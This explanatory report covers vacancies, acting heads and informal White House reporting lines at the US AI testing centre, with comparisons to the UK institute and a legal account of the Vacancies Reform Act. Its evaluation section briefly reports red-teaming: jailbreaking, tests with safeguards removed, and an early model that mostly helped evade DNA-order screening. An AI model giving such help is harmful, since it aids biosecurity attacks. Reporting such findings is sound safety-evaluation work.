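# Vacant Directorships and Changing Reporting Lines in Government AI Safety Institutes

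## What do government AI safety institutes do, and why does it matter who runs them?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods and guidance for testing them. Its main activity is model evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures a developer adds so that the model refuses, or a filter blocks, requests for help with things like cyberattacks. Institutes concentrate on "frontier" models, the most capable models at a given time.

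Britain and the United States founded the first two government AI safety institutes in 2023. The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

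The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) gave itself three functions in its first months: evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and academics. The US centre has a more commercial role. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent US interests abroad. Neither body has regulatory powers. The UK institute does not declare any system "safe", and it leaves release decisions to the companies.

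### One evaluation, from access to report

The UK's AI Security Institute described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Some recent dates and results come from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public on 17 November 2026.

An evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement in which a company gives an institute access to its models, which no law requires it to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US centre, told its advisory committee in March 2026 that the centre had memoranda with three frontier developers (NIST, 2026). These gave the centre privileged access to models before and after release, provided for confidential sharing of results, and waived the companies' terms of service. The waiver matters because testers spend much of their time "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into breaking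 its own rules, which ordinary users are not allowed to do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on older partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The terms therefore depend partly on politics, and someone must have the authority to accept them for the government.

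Someone must also choose which models to test. The UK institute said in 2024 that it could not test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power was used in training and how widely the developer would make the model available.

The UK institute then drafts much of its report before it has the model. Staff write down the tests, the scoring and the sort of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment, and the team needs approval before it starts work on the model. The aim is to maintain quality under time pressure, since a release date may be close. Settling the method early probably also makes it harder for an official who dislikes a result to reopen debate about the method afterwards.

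Companies give institutes varying degrees of access to their models. The UK institute asks for a version of the model without trained-in refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own testers. A determined attacker might remove the safeguards, so a tester who cannot do the same will underestimate the danger. In the United States, NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Because this material is sensitive, the UK institute gives each group of staff only the information it needs and uses code names for companies and individual exercises.

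Testing comes in three tiers. In the lightest, software puts large sets of questions and tasks to the model, which takes one to two weeks including the report. If something surprising turns up, specialists spend another week or two working by hand to draw out that ability. For a large jump in capability, the institute brings in full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the safeguards and probe the model's knowledge. It may also run trials of how much the model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. This tier can take several weeks. The institute called the scheme a work in progress. Moving up a tier takes staff time and may run past the company's release date, so the decision needs someone who can commit the staff and risk an argument over the date.

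Pre-release testing runs on a tight schedule. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one test by a private evaluator rather than a government institute. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio returned preliminary findings on 30 October, received revised versions of the model on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. A three-week wait for a signature would have used up almost all the time between access and release.

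The same case shows why the private report to the company can matter more than the public one. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of such requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Because SecureBio's interim report reached people who could act on it in time, OpenAI supplied a version before release that refused every such request.

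Someone must also decide who may read the results. The UK's AI Security Institute aims to publish a selection, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into the network in every completed run. Publishing such a result about a product already on sale is awkward for a government, and it needed somebody's approval. Results can also appear in a company's own documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the earlier model, has sections on the UK institute's evaluations.

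Other findings go only to officials. The US centre chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings in experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of its stated goals is to pass findings to the government's national-security community. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials withheld a report or nobody wrote one. Withholding a report may be right if the text would help an attacker, but officials may also do it to spare someone embarrassment, and which of these happens depends heavily on who makes the decision.

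### Why the director's standing matters

The institute could not have compelled the company to act at any stage in this sequence, and most institutes are in the same position. When the AI Security Institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, it credited the companies with providing in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A company can honour an agreement and still provide much less than that, or provide it late. It has reason to share more if it expects the institute to keep secrets, find real problems and have ministers' attention. A tax authority keeps its legal powers when its top post is empty, but an institute that relies on companies' consent may have less to offer them, even though its agreements remain in place.

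Much of an institute's daily work doesn't need a director. At the US centre, according to NIST, one team manages the partnership agreements while other staff write reports and briefings for government. But committing the government to new terms takes delegated authority, which may lie with the parent body, the ministry or agency that houses the institute and controls its budget, staff and publications. In that case, the director's job is to get the parent body to sign. A director matters for publications too, because scientists can vouch for a result but are badly placed to defend its release against an angry company or a nervous minister.

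Money and recruitment also depend on rank. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Someone has to defend a budget that small inside a large department. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert from when the UK institute had around 250 staff, noted that it employs researchers and engineers who would typically work at frontier AI companies, and offered the deputy director a salary of £81,000 to £117,800. An institute that cannot compete on pay has to attract people through its purpose and leadership, so senior candidates will want to know who will run it.

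A director also represents the institute. When the AI Security Institute advertised for a director in 2026, it asked for a record of advising ministers and the most senior civil servants, and of answering for that advice under scrutiny. It also wanted someone who could build coalitions with foreign partners, national-security agencies and industry. Staff can prepare the meetings this work involves, but they cannot easily make promises on the institute's behalf.

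How much an institute depends on one person varies with its design. According to a job description published by the UK's AI Security Institute, its chief research officer leads jointly with the director and is personally accountable for scientific and technical impact. The institute also says that staff in its strategy unit support ministers directly. An institute with this structure could lose its director and keep its technical direction. Difficulties would appear first in new commitments and disputed cases, such as working with a company that has never shared a model before, or handling a finding that a minister does not want published.

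### Vacancies, acting heads and reporting lines

A vacancy is a period in which no one permanently holds a post. During that period, an acting or interim head may run the body, even full time, until a permanent head arrives. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, led the UK institute as interim head, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*.

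In a dual role, one person holds two posts at once, often because one of them is vacant. NIST (2026) announced on 6 July that Arvind Raman had been confirmed as its director. Two weeks later he was also acting head of the US centre, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). This gives the institute a head with senior rank, but the person who should argue for its share of the budget also decides how that budget is divided.

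A reporting line is the chain of officials who can instruct an institute. The formal line is set by law or delegation. In Britain it runs from the institute's director to a director general in the science ministry, then to the ministry's top civil servant and the secretary of state. Russell Reynolds Associates, the firm recruiting a director general, listed oversight of the institute among the duties. That post can also be filled temporarily. Ollie Ilott took it on in August 2025, and his biography gives his title as *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

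An informal reporting line consists of the people whose instructions staff follow in practice. The US centre formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, but ABC News reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. Staff tend to respond first to the informal line, although the formal line determines who may sign, spend and dismiss. When the two differ, staff may take instructions from someone who isn't formally responsible for the result, and the person who is responsible may learn of those instructions later.

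### Where institutes sit

An institute's place in government determines how long its formal reporting line is and what kind of officials are on it. The US centre is a unit inside a standards agency. Its staff work alongside measurement specialists and at some distance from day-to-day politics, but there are extra layers between them and the people making AI policy. The UK's AI Security Institute is, in effect, a directorate of a ministry. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Being close to ministers helps it with money and access, but its reports come from inside a political department.

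South Korea placed its AI Safety Institute within the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A host like that can supply laboratories, payroll and a management that stays in place when the safety institute's head leaves, but the head must also satisfy the host's president. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, is instead a network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. The testers keep their jobs and managers when the network's coordinator changes, but a foreign partner or a company may struggle to find one person who can speak for all the members.

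### Work, credibility and long-term direction

An empty post or an unclear reporting line could harm an institute's work, credibility or long-term direction, and the evidence for each kind of harm is different.

An institute's work is the easiest to count. Harm would show as fewer evaluations, reports or new agreements than the same institute produced before, tests that finish after the model is on sale, or technical jobs that stay unfilled. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* gives one such baseline, with five posts dated October 2026 alone. Publication counts are a limited measure, though, because so much testing is confidential. If an institute stops publishing, that is direct evidence of harm to publication, but concluding that testing has also stopped would call for more evidence, such as companies' system cards that no longer mention the institute, or testimony from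 staff.

An institute is credible when companies, allied governments, legislators and researchers believe that its findings are competent and that nobody has distorted them. Worried quotes from outside experts are weak evidence that its credibility has suffered. A developer cutting back access or an ally dropping joint tests would be better evidence. The US centre still had a willing partner in July 2026, when it and the UK institute published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of a model called Kimi K3. A documented case of an official altering or suppressing a finding for political reasons would be stronger evidence still.

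Damage to an institute's long-term direction takes the longest to appear. The signs would be research programmes that stop halfway, priorities that change with each new head, and senior scientists who leave without successors. An elected government may also change an institute's aims on purpose, as Lutnick did openly in 2025, and people who dislike the new aims will be tempted to blame disorder in the leadership. A leadership gap is the more likely cause when nobody seems to have chosen the change, or when the aims keep being reversed before the research can be finished.

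## What has happened to the leadership and reporting line of the US centre?

The US centre's first director left on 5 February 2025, and between then and 5 December 2026 the centre had a permanent director for about three months. The director of NIST, its parent body, must be confirmed by the Senate, and NIST had no confirmed director from the end of 2024 until mid-2026. From about April 2026 White House officials became increasingly involved in the centre's affairs, although it formally remained part of NIST and the Commerce Department.

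| Period | Head of the US centre | Head of NIST | Reported White House role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Feb – 28 Dec 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly | Laurie Locascio | – |
| 28 Dec 2024 – 5 Feb 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Acting head | – |
| 5 Feb 2025 – Apr 2026 | No permanent director | Acting head | – |
| Apr 2026, about four days | Collin Burns (disputed) | Acting head | Commerce secretary invites two White House officials to co-manage the centre |
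| 23 Apr – 30 Jun 2026 | Chris Fall | Acting head | One of the two holds his own technical meetings |
| 30 Jun – 20 Jul 2026 | Chris Fall | Arvind Raman | – |
| 20 Jul – 19 Nov 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman | Plan to move three senior officials; informal reporting to a White House office |
| Since 19 Nov 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman | One of the two invited officials leaves; the intelligence chief takes over his office for now |

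### The first director and the first vacancy

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and appointed its leaders about three months later. The department named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly was to manage the institute and coordinate with NIST, Commerce and other agencies, and Tabassi was to lead the main technical programmes, according to a summary dated 7 February by the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

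Kelly stayed for a year and oversaw the first agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she was leaving on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after President Trump returned to office.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left. A newsletter from NIST (2025) gives her last day as 28 December 2024 and names Chuck Romine as acting director. Craig Burkhardt arrived in January as a White House appointee to the deputy's post and took over as acting head, according to the Commerce Department's *Craig Burkhardt*, his official biography. So when Kelly left, the next official up the chain was new and in a temporary role. Axios (2025) reported on 10 February that Burkhardt was also fielding questions from Congress about Trump's executive orders, and that NIST housed the government's semiconductor programme, which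 Trump had repeatedly attacked. Trump had not nominated a permanent director. The institute's staff were absent from that week's international AI summit in Paris.

Later that month the institute's survival came into doubt. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target staff still on probation, which typically lasts a year in US agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, so a cut of about 15% across NIST could have removed most of the people who tested AI models.

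Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The institute had no permanent director at the time, which is some evidence that such a body can defend itself without one, though someone more senior may have protected it. Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary, and he took office in the same week as the reports of dismissals. Public accounts don't establish whether he or anyone else intervened.

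The name in the Axios story came from a draft press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. By 10 June, twelve days after the story, Lutnick had announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". The second renaming, in autumn 2026, also happened while the centre had no permanent director.

### Who ran the centre until April 2026?

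Probably nobody held the directorship permanently between Kelly's departure and April 2026, although the evidence is mostly that sources don't mention a permanent director. NIST (2025) listed recent leadership changes in slides dated 10 June 2025 for its advisory committee. Six of the seven officials listed were acting, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel, as was Burkhardt above them. The same slides introduced the renamed centre but named no director. An organisation chart from NIST (2009), updated on 22 September 2025, still listed Burkhardt as acting director, some weeks after Axios had expected his permitted time in the role to end.

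In March 2026 NIST briefed the same committee on its AI work, and Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, introduced the centre. On its own, this is weak evidence of a vacancy, because the heads of units did not give all the introductions. A division chief introduced NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in the same presentation. But it does indicate that Kane was doing some of the representative work that a director would normally do.

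This account is hard to reconcile with Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, published in July 2026, which called Chris Fall the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. It named Collin Burns as his predecessor but did not identify the first. That may have been Kelly, although she had left seventeen months earlier, or someone who led the centre in an acting capacity during 2025. Most likely, Kane and other senior staff ran daily operations and referred decisions needing more authority to Burkhardt or the commerce secretary. If anyone was formally acting director, NIST publicised it very little.

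### Collin Burns: removed, or never quite appointed?

In April 2026 the administration chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Straight Arrow News reported that he lasted four days. Accounts differ on whether he had properly taken up the job, who ended his appointment and why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director. According to MeriTalk, which summarised the Post's story, they removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company, which had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had declared Anthropic a risk to the national-security supply chain.

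*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and then selected Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal, which published the article, later noted that an earlier version had said Burns would leave the centre. The correction brings the article closer to the department's position that he had not fully started.

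The two versions differ less on the sequence of events than they seem to. A new employee can hold a post while still completing onboarding in the first week, so Burns could have been director but not yet fully onboarded when officials told him to go. ABC News described the centre's director as hired and then fired within days, which is close to the Post's account.

The more important disagreement is over who made the decision. Commerce presented it as the department's own and gave no reason. According to the Post, the White House overruled the department's choice to head a small technical unit, two levels below the commerce secretary, because of where he had worked. The Post's account better explains the speed of the reversal. Burns's time at Anthropic was on his public LinkedIn profile, so Commerce presumably knew about it when it chose him. The department may not have cleared the choice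 with the White House, or it may have misjudged the reaction. Either would be the kind of coordination failure that White House officials complained about six months later. However, the evidence is second-hand, and no public document settles who made the decision.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had a more conventional background for a federal science job. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the latter half of Trump's first term, after holding senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He came to the centre after nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A Commerce spokesman told Mitchell that the department had selected Fall as "the next Director" and that he would bring scientific leadership to the evaluation of frontier models. The spokesman gave no indication that the appointment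 was temporary.

He took over shortly before a confrontation between the government and Anthropic. In June Lutnick imposed export controls that led to the withdrawal of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Lutnick discussing wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The centre's director evidently played a part in the dispute, but the commerce secretary made the decisions.

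On Monday 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributed the news to two sources familiar with the matter. The department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances, and Quartz (2026) reported that it had given no reason and that a spokesperson for the president had declined to comment.

Two conflicting explanations have circulated since. In a letter, members of Congress described Fall as ousted. A Commerce official told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took office on 30 June, so if the official was right, the search for Fall's replacement began almost as soon as Raman arrived.

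The official's explanation has some weaknesses. The department announced Fall in April without mentioning a time limit, and it had no successor ready when he left. In a planned handover, he would normally have stayed until there was one. A review of candidates already under way would fit either a temporary appointment or a decision to push him out. Fall may also have resigned because he knew his superiors were looking for someone else, in which case both "resigned" and "ousted" would be fair. The public evidence supports the date of his departure but little about its cause.

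### The vacancy since July 2026

Commerce said on the day of the resignation that Raman would "continue to oversee" the centre and also serve as its acting director. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier, ending a 549-day gap after Locascio's departure. With his appointment as acting director, the centre's staff no longer had a separate director between them and the head of NIST.

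The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". ABC News found no permanent leader in place on 8 November. NIST's news list on 5 December included no appointment, and the post had then been vacant for 138 days.

The centre had a permanent director for roughly 14% of the 668 days from 5 February 2025 to 5 December 2026. That figure includes 88 days for Fall, counted from 23 April, when the Daily Signal reported his selection, and about four days for Burns. Excluding Burns, because he never finished onboarding, lowers the share to 13%.

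Other uncertainties affect the share more than Burns's four days do. MeriTalk placed Fall's selection a week after the Post's report on Burns, so Fall may have started slightly later than 23 April, which would lower the share by about one percentage point. An unpublicised permanent director in 2025 would raise it a great deal, but nothing in NIST's published material suggests there was one. If Fall's appointment was temporary from the outset, as the Commerce official maintained, the centre has had a permanent director for at most four days since Kelly left.

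For more than fourteen months, from Kelly's departure until April 2026, neither the centre nor NIST had a permanent head. Fall then spent most of his time as the centre's director under an acting NIST director. He and Raman were both in post for only 20 days, from 30 June to 20 July. This was the only time since February 2025, about 3% of the period, when the centre had both its own director and a Senate-confirmed head of NIST above it. A temporary head can usually turn to a permanent superior for backing in a dispute over money or publication. Until the summer of 2026, the centre's leaders had no permanent superior within NIST, and the nearest was the commerce secretary. Most of the people who might have made long-term commitments for the centre had reason to expect that they would soon be gone.

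### The formal reporting line

The centre's formal reporting line has stayed the same. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who is also under secretary of commerce for standards and technology and answers to the commerce secretary. When Lutnick reformed the institute in June 2025, NIST stated in its slides that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST".

The centre also stayed within NIST when it was renamed in 2026. By 30 September NIST had changed the title and wording of its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 12 October news agencies were using the centre's new name. In early December NIST still described the centre as its own, and was asking for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide issued under the joint label "NIST CAISSI". No reported order has transferred the centre, its budget or its legal authority to the White House.

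### How the White House became involved

Lutnick reportedly invited two officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, who was then the national cyber director, a post that coordinates cybersecurity policy across government. The technology news site The Information reported the invitation, citing an unnamed senior Commerce official, and Reuters relayed the report on 12 October 2026. The report dated the invitation to six months earlier, or about April, the month in which Burns arrived and left and Fall took over. Reuters could not immediately reach the Commerce Department or the White House for comment.

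It isn't clear what co-management involved. In June, Axios reported that Cairncross and Fall were both holding technical meetings in Washington. They may have been dividing the work, or dealing separately with the same companies. Cairncross was also at odds with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him. Companies therefore had several places to take safety concerns, and Amazon did not start with the body set up to examine them.

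White House advisers were changing too. David Sacks, one of the main designers of the administration's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work. His colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, were about to leave. Anyone at the centre who had built working relationships with these offices in the spring might have had to build new ones by the autumn.

On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious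 organisations. Reuters described Clayton's job as coordinating federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. That job overlaps with the work of the centre, which tests frontier models and deals with their developers, but the announcement did not put the centre under him.

Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials, so it is unclear how much of the centre's technical leadership was due to leave NIST. A White House official said the move was planned because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House was making decisions on AI.

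That explanation is plausible, given the Burns episode and the competing meetings in June, but it is one side's account of a dispute between two parts of government. According to the Commerce official, Lutnick had already offered to share control in April, which implies that the department had tried to solve the problem. If both officials were telling the truth, either the White House never fully took up the offer, or joint management went ahead and the problems continued. In the second case, moving people to the White House would address a problem that shared control had not solved and may have made worse.

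ABC News reported the informal line to the White House on 8 November, citing two former government officials who knew about what it called ongoing conversations. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The story did not name the White House office involved. The arrangement may be a later stage of the October plan or a looser substitute for it. The difference matters because an official who moves to the White House may get a new manager, while one who stays at NIST and reports informally has a second one.

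The reports have separate sources, but a White House official, a Commerce official and two former officials all described the centre's staff as answering more directly to the White House. None of them said publicly, or in a document that others could check, who could now give the staff instructions. When the Associated Press asked about the centre for the November story, the White House did not answer the specific questions and pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. By then the centre had stopped publishing evaluation reports, and critics of the arrangement feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

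### Changes at the White House in November

The October plan soon lost one of its two supervisors, Cairncross, whose departure became public on 19 November. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Stephen Miller, one of the president's closest aides, had reportedly pushed for the removal, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. No report connected the removal to Cairncross's role at the centre. The White House named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director.

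That arrangement changed within days. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the office temporarily, on top of his intelligence and AI duties, while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Clayton was taking on this third role within about four months of his July confirmation hearing as intelligence director.

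Davies may not be able to take over quickly. Matishak noted that Democrats would control the Senate from January. Leadership was also unsettled at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which contributes experts to the centre's national-security testing taskforce. The president's nominee to lead the agency was already in trouble after refusing to answer senators' questions about the 2020 election.

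Cairncross's exit also left the centre's informal reporting line unclear. If Lutnick invited the cyber director's office to help manage the centre, Clayton has taken over that role with the office's other work. If he invited Cairncross personally, Kratsios may now be the only co-manager. Either way, Clayton could claim a say through the Super Intelligence Force. Raman, as director of NIST and acting head of the centre, remains the official formally responsible for its work.

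## What can an acting head do, and for how long?

Different rules apply to the two posts that Arvind Raman holds. The Senate must confirm the director of NIST, so a federal statute limits who may run NIST temporarily and for how long. The Commerce Department chooses the US centre's director itself, so the statute doesn't apply to the centre and the department can leave the job unfilled indefinitely.

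### The Vacancies Reform Act

Congress passed the Federal Vacancies Reform Act in 1998 because departments had been filling senior posts for long periods with people the Senate had never approved. The Act (5 U.S.C. §§ 3345–3349d) covers executive-branch posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent. GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, a guide from Congress's audit office, lists a few exceptions, such as seats on the boards that govern some independent agencies.

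When the holder of a covered post dies, resigns or can no longer do the job, the "first assistant", usually the top deputy, automatically becomes acting head. The president may instead pick someone the Senate has confirmed for another post anywhere in government, or a senior employee who worked at the same agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. An acting head normally has all the powers of the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), a legal guide for Congress.

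The president's nominee for the permanent job generally can't serve as acting head while awaiting Senate confirmation, though there are exceptions, mainly for people who were already the deputy. This is probably why Jay Clayton, who already held a Senate-confirmed post, replaced Kirsten Davies as temporary head of the White House cyber office once she was to seek confirmation for the permanent job.

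An acting head may serve for up to 210 days from the start of the vacancy, and a change of acting head does not restart the count. The limit is 300 days if the post is vacant when a new president takes office or becomes vacant in the next 60 days. The 300 days run from the inauguration or the start of the vacancy, whichever is later.

An acting head may also serve while the president's first nomination is before the Senate, even if the president submits it after the original period has run out. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, an acting head may serve for another 210 days. The same applies to a second nomination, but a third does not extend the time further. At most, acting heads could run an agency for 720 days after a change of president, plus the time the Senate spent on the two nominations.

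Once the time limit runs out, only the head of the agency may carry out duties that the law reserves for the vacant post. If anyone else does so, the action has "no force or effect" under the U.S. Code, and later approval cannot make it valid.

However, the Act has no provision for removing an acting head who stays too long. In March 2018 GAO reported that Nancy Berryhill had overstayed as acting head of the Social Security Administration. According to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2025), she reportedly soon gave up the acting role and returned to her permanent job as a deputy commissioner. Several lawsuits then challenged decisions that had depended on her authority. Only someone harmed by a decision, such as a regulated company, can bring such a lawsuit. NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, so few people could sue over it.

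### A worked example: the director of NIST

Laurie Locascio's last day as NIST director was 28 December 2024. The post was empty when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so the 300-day limit applied and ran to 16 November. Chuck Romine and then Craig Burkhardt served as acting director, and the same limit covered both. NIST still listed Burkhardt as acting director in late September 2025, within the 300 days. The ordinary 210-day limit, counted from the inauguration, would have ended on 18 August.

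After 16 November, acting service was lawful only if a nomination was before the Senate or had recently failed there. Raman took office on 30 June 2026, so the Senate must have been considering his nomination for part of that time. If it arrived by 16 November, acting service could have continued without a break. Otherwise, only the commerce secretary could carry out duties reserved for NIST's director until it arrived.

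Burkhardt's eligibility to act is less certain than the dates. He became deputy after Locascio had left, and he appears to have come from outside the agency too late to meet the 90-day rule. His eligibility therefore seems to depend on whether a deputy who arrives during a vacancy counts as the first assistant. GAO and successive administrations have said since 2001 that such a deputy does, but several courts have disagreed.

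The main recent court cases concern US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. On 17 August 2026, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in the western United States in *USA v. Jackson* that only a first assistant in post when the vacancy arose takes over automatically. Four days later, the Second Circuit found in *Office of the New York State Attorney General v. United States* (2026) that an acting US attorney in New York had not validly held the role.

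The government has appealed to the Supreme Court. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the justices were due to discuss on 4 December whether to hear the cases. No court has ruled on Burkhardt's position, and both appeals rulings came after Raman took over. But if the Supreme Court agrees with the appeals courts, a future president will find it harder to appoint a new deputy at NIST and have that person run the agency immediately.

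### A worked example: the director of the US centre

The Commerce Department created the centre by its own decision and named, without a Senate vote, Elizabeth Kelly, Collin Burns and Chris Fall to lead it. The Act therefore does not cover the directorship, and the department can make anyone acting director for any length of time, or have no acting director.

If the Act's limits for more senior jobs had applied to this one, the first vacancy would have been too long. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, within 60 days of the inauguration, so the 300-day limit would have run to 2 December 2025. The department did not choose Burns until April 2026, more than four months later. The current vacancy would still have been within the limit on 5 December 2026, because 210 days from 20 July, when Fall's resignation became public, would end in mid-February 2027.

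The post is also much easier to fill because it is outside the Act. In April the department dropped Burns and selected Fall within days, which would have been impossible if the Senate had to confirm each of them. The Senate may be partly responsible for a long vacancy at NIST, but a long vacancy at the centre must be due to the administration's own choices, the time it takes to recruit and vet someone, or a lack of willing candidates.

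### How work continues when nobody is acting

If nobody is formally acting, an agency can keep operating through delegation, in which an official who holds a legal power authorises someone else to use it. The delegate keeps their own title, and departments often describe them as "performing the duties of" the vacant post.

Delegation has limits when the vacant post is Senate-confirmed. These limits began to apply to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in March 2026, when the White House missed a deadline for nominating a director. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a Stanford law professor who studies vacancies, explained in Bloomberg Law's *White House’s Missed Deadline on CDC Pick Constrains Acting Role* (2026) that someone running the agency by delegation could perform only the duties that the law allows a director to delegate. Duties reserved for the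 director would go to the health secretary.

Officials can delegate most of their powers to subordinates, because courts usually presume that Congress allows it unless there is evidence otherwise. A government could therefore use delegation to avoid the Act's time limits almost completely. The Interior Department used 32 temporary orders over three years to delegate the powers of the director of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, until a court ruled the practice unlawful.

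Courts disagree about how many of an office's duties can be delegated. In 2022 one appeals court held that the Act does not stop a department from delegating every duty that can legally be delegated, though it accepted that this left the Act with a "vanishingly small" scope. In 2025 another rejected the delegation of all of a US attorney's powers because it created a US attorney in everything but name. Miller's court took a similar view in August 2026, according to *Cato’s Berry* (2026), a news release from the Cato Institute, a think tank that had filed a brief in the case. In the New York case, *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, government lawyers Sauer, Duva and colleagues have asked the Supreme Court to decide this question as well.

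It also matters who delegates the powers. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Widakuswara v. Lake* that Kari Lake could not serve, either formally or in effect, as acting chief executive of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded broadcasters. The previous acting chief executive had tried to delegate the job's powers to her, but the court found that only the secretary of state could have done so.

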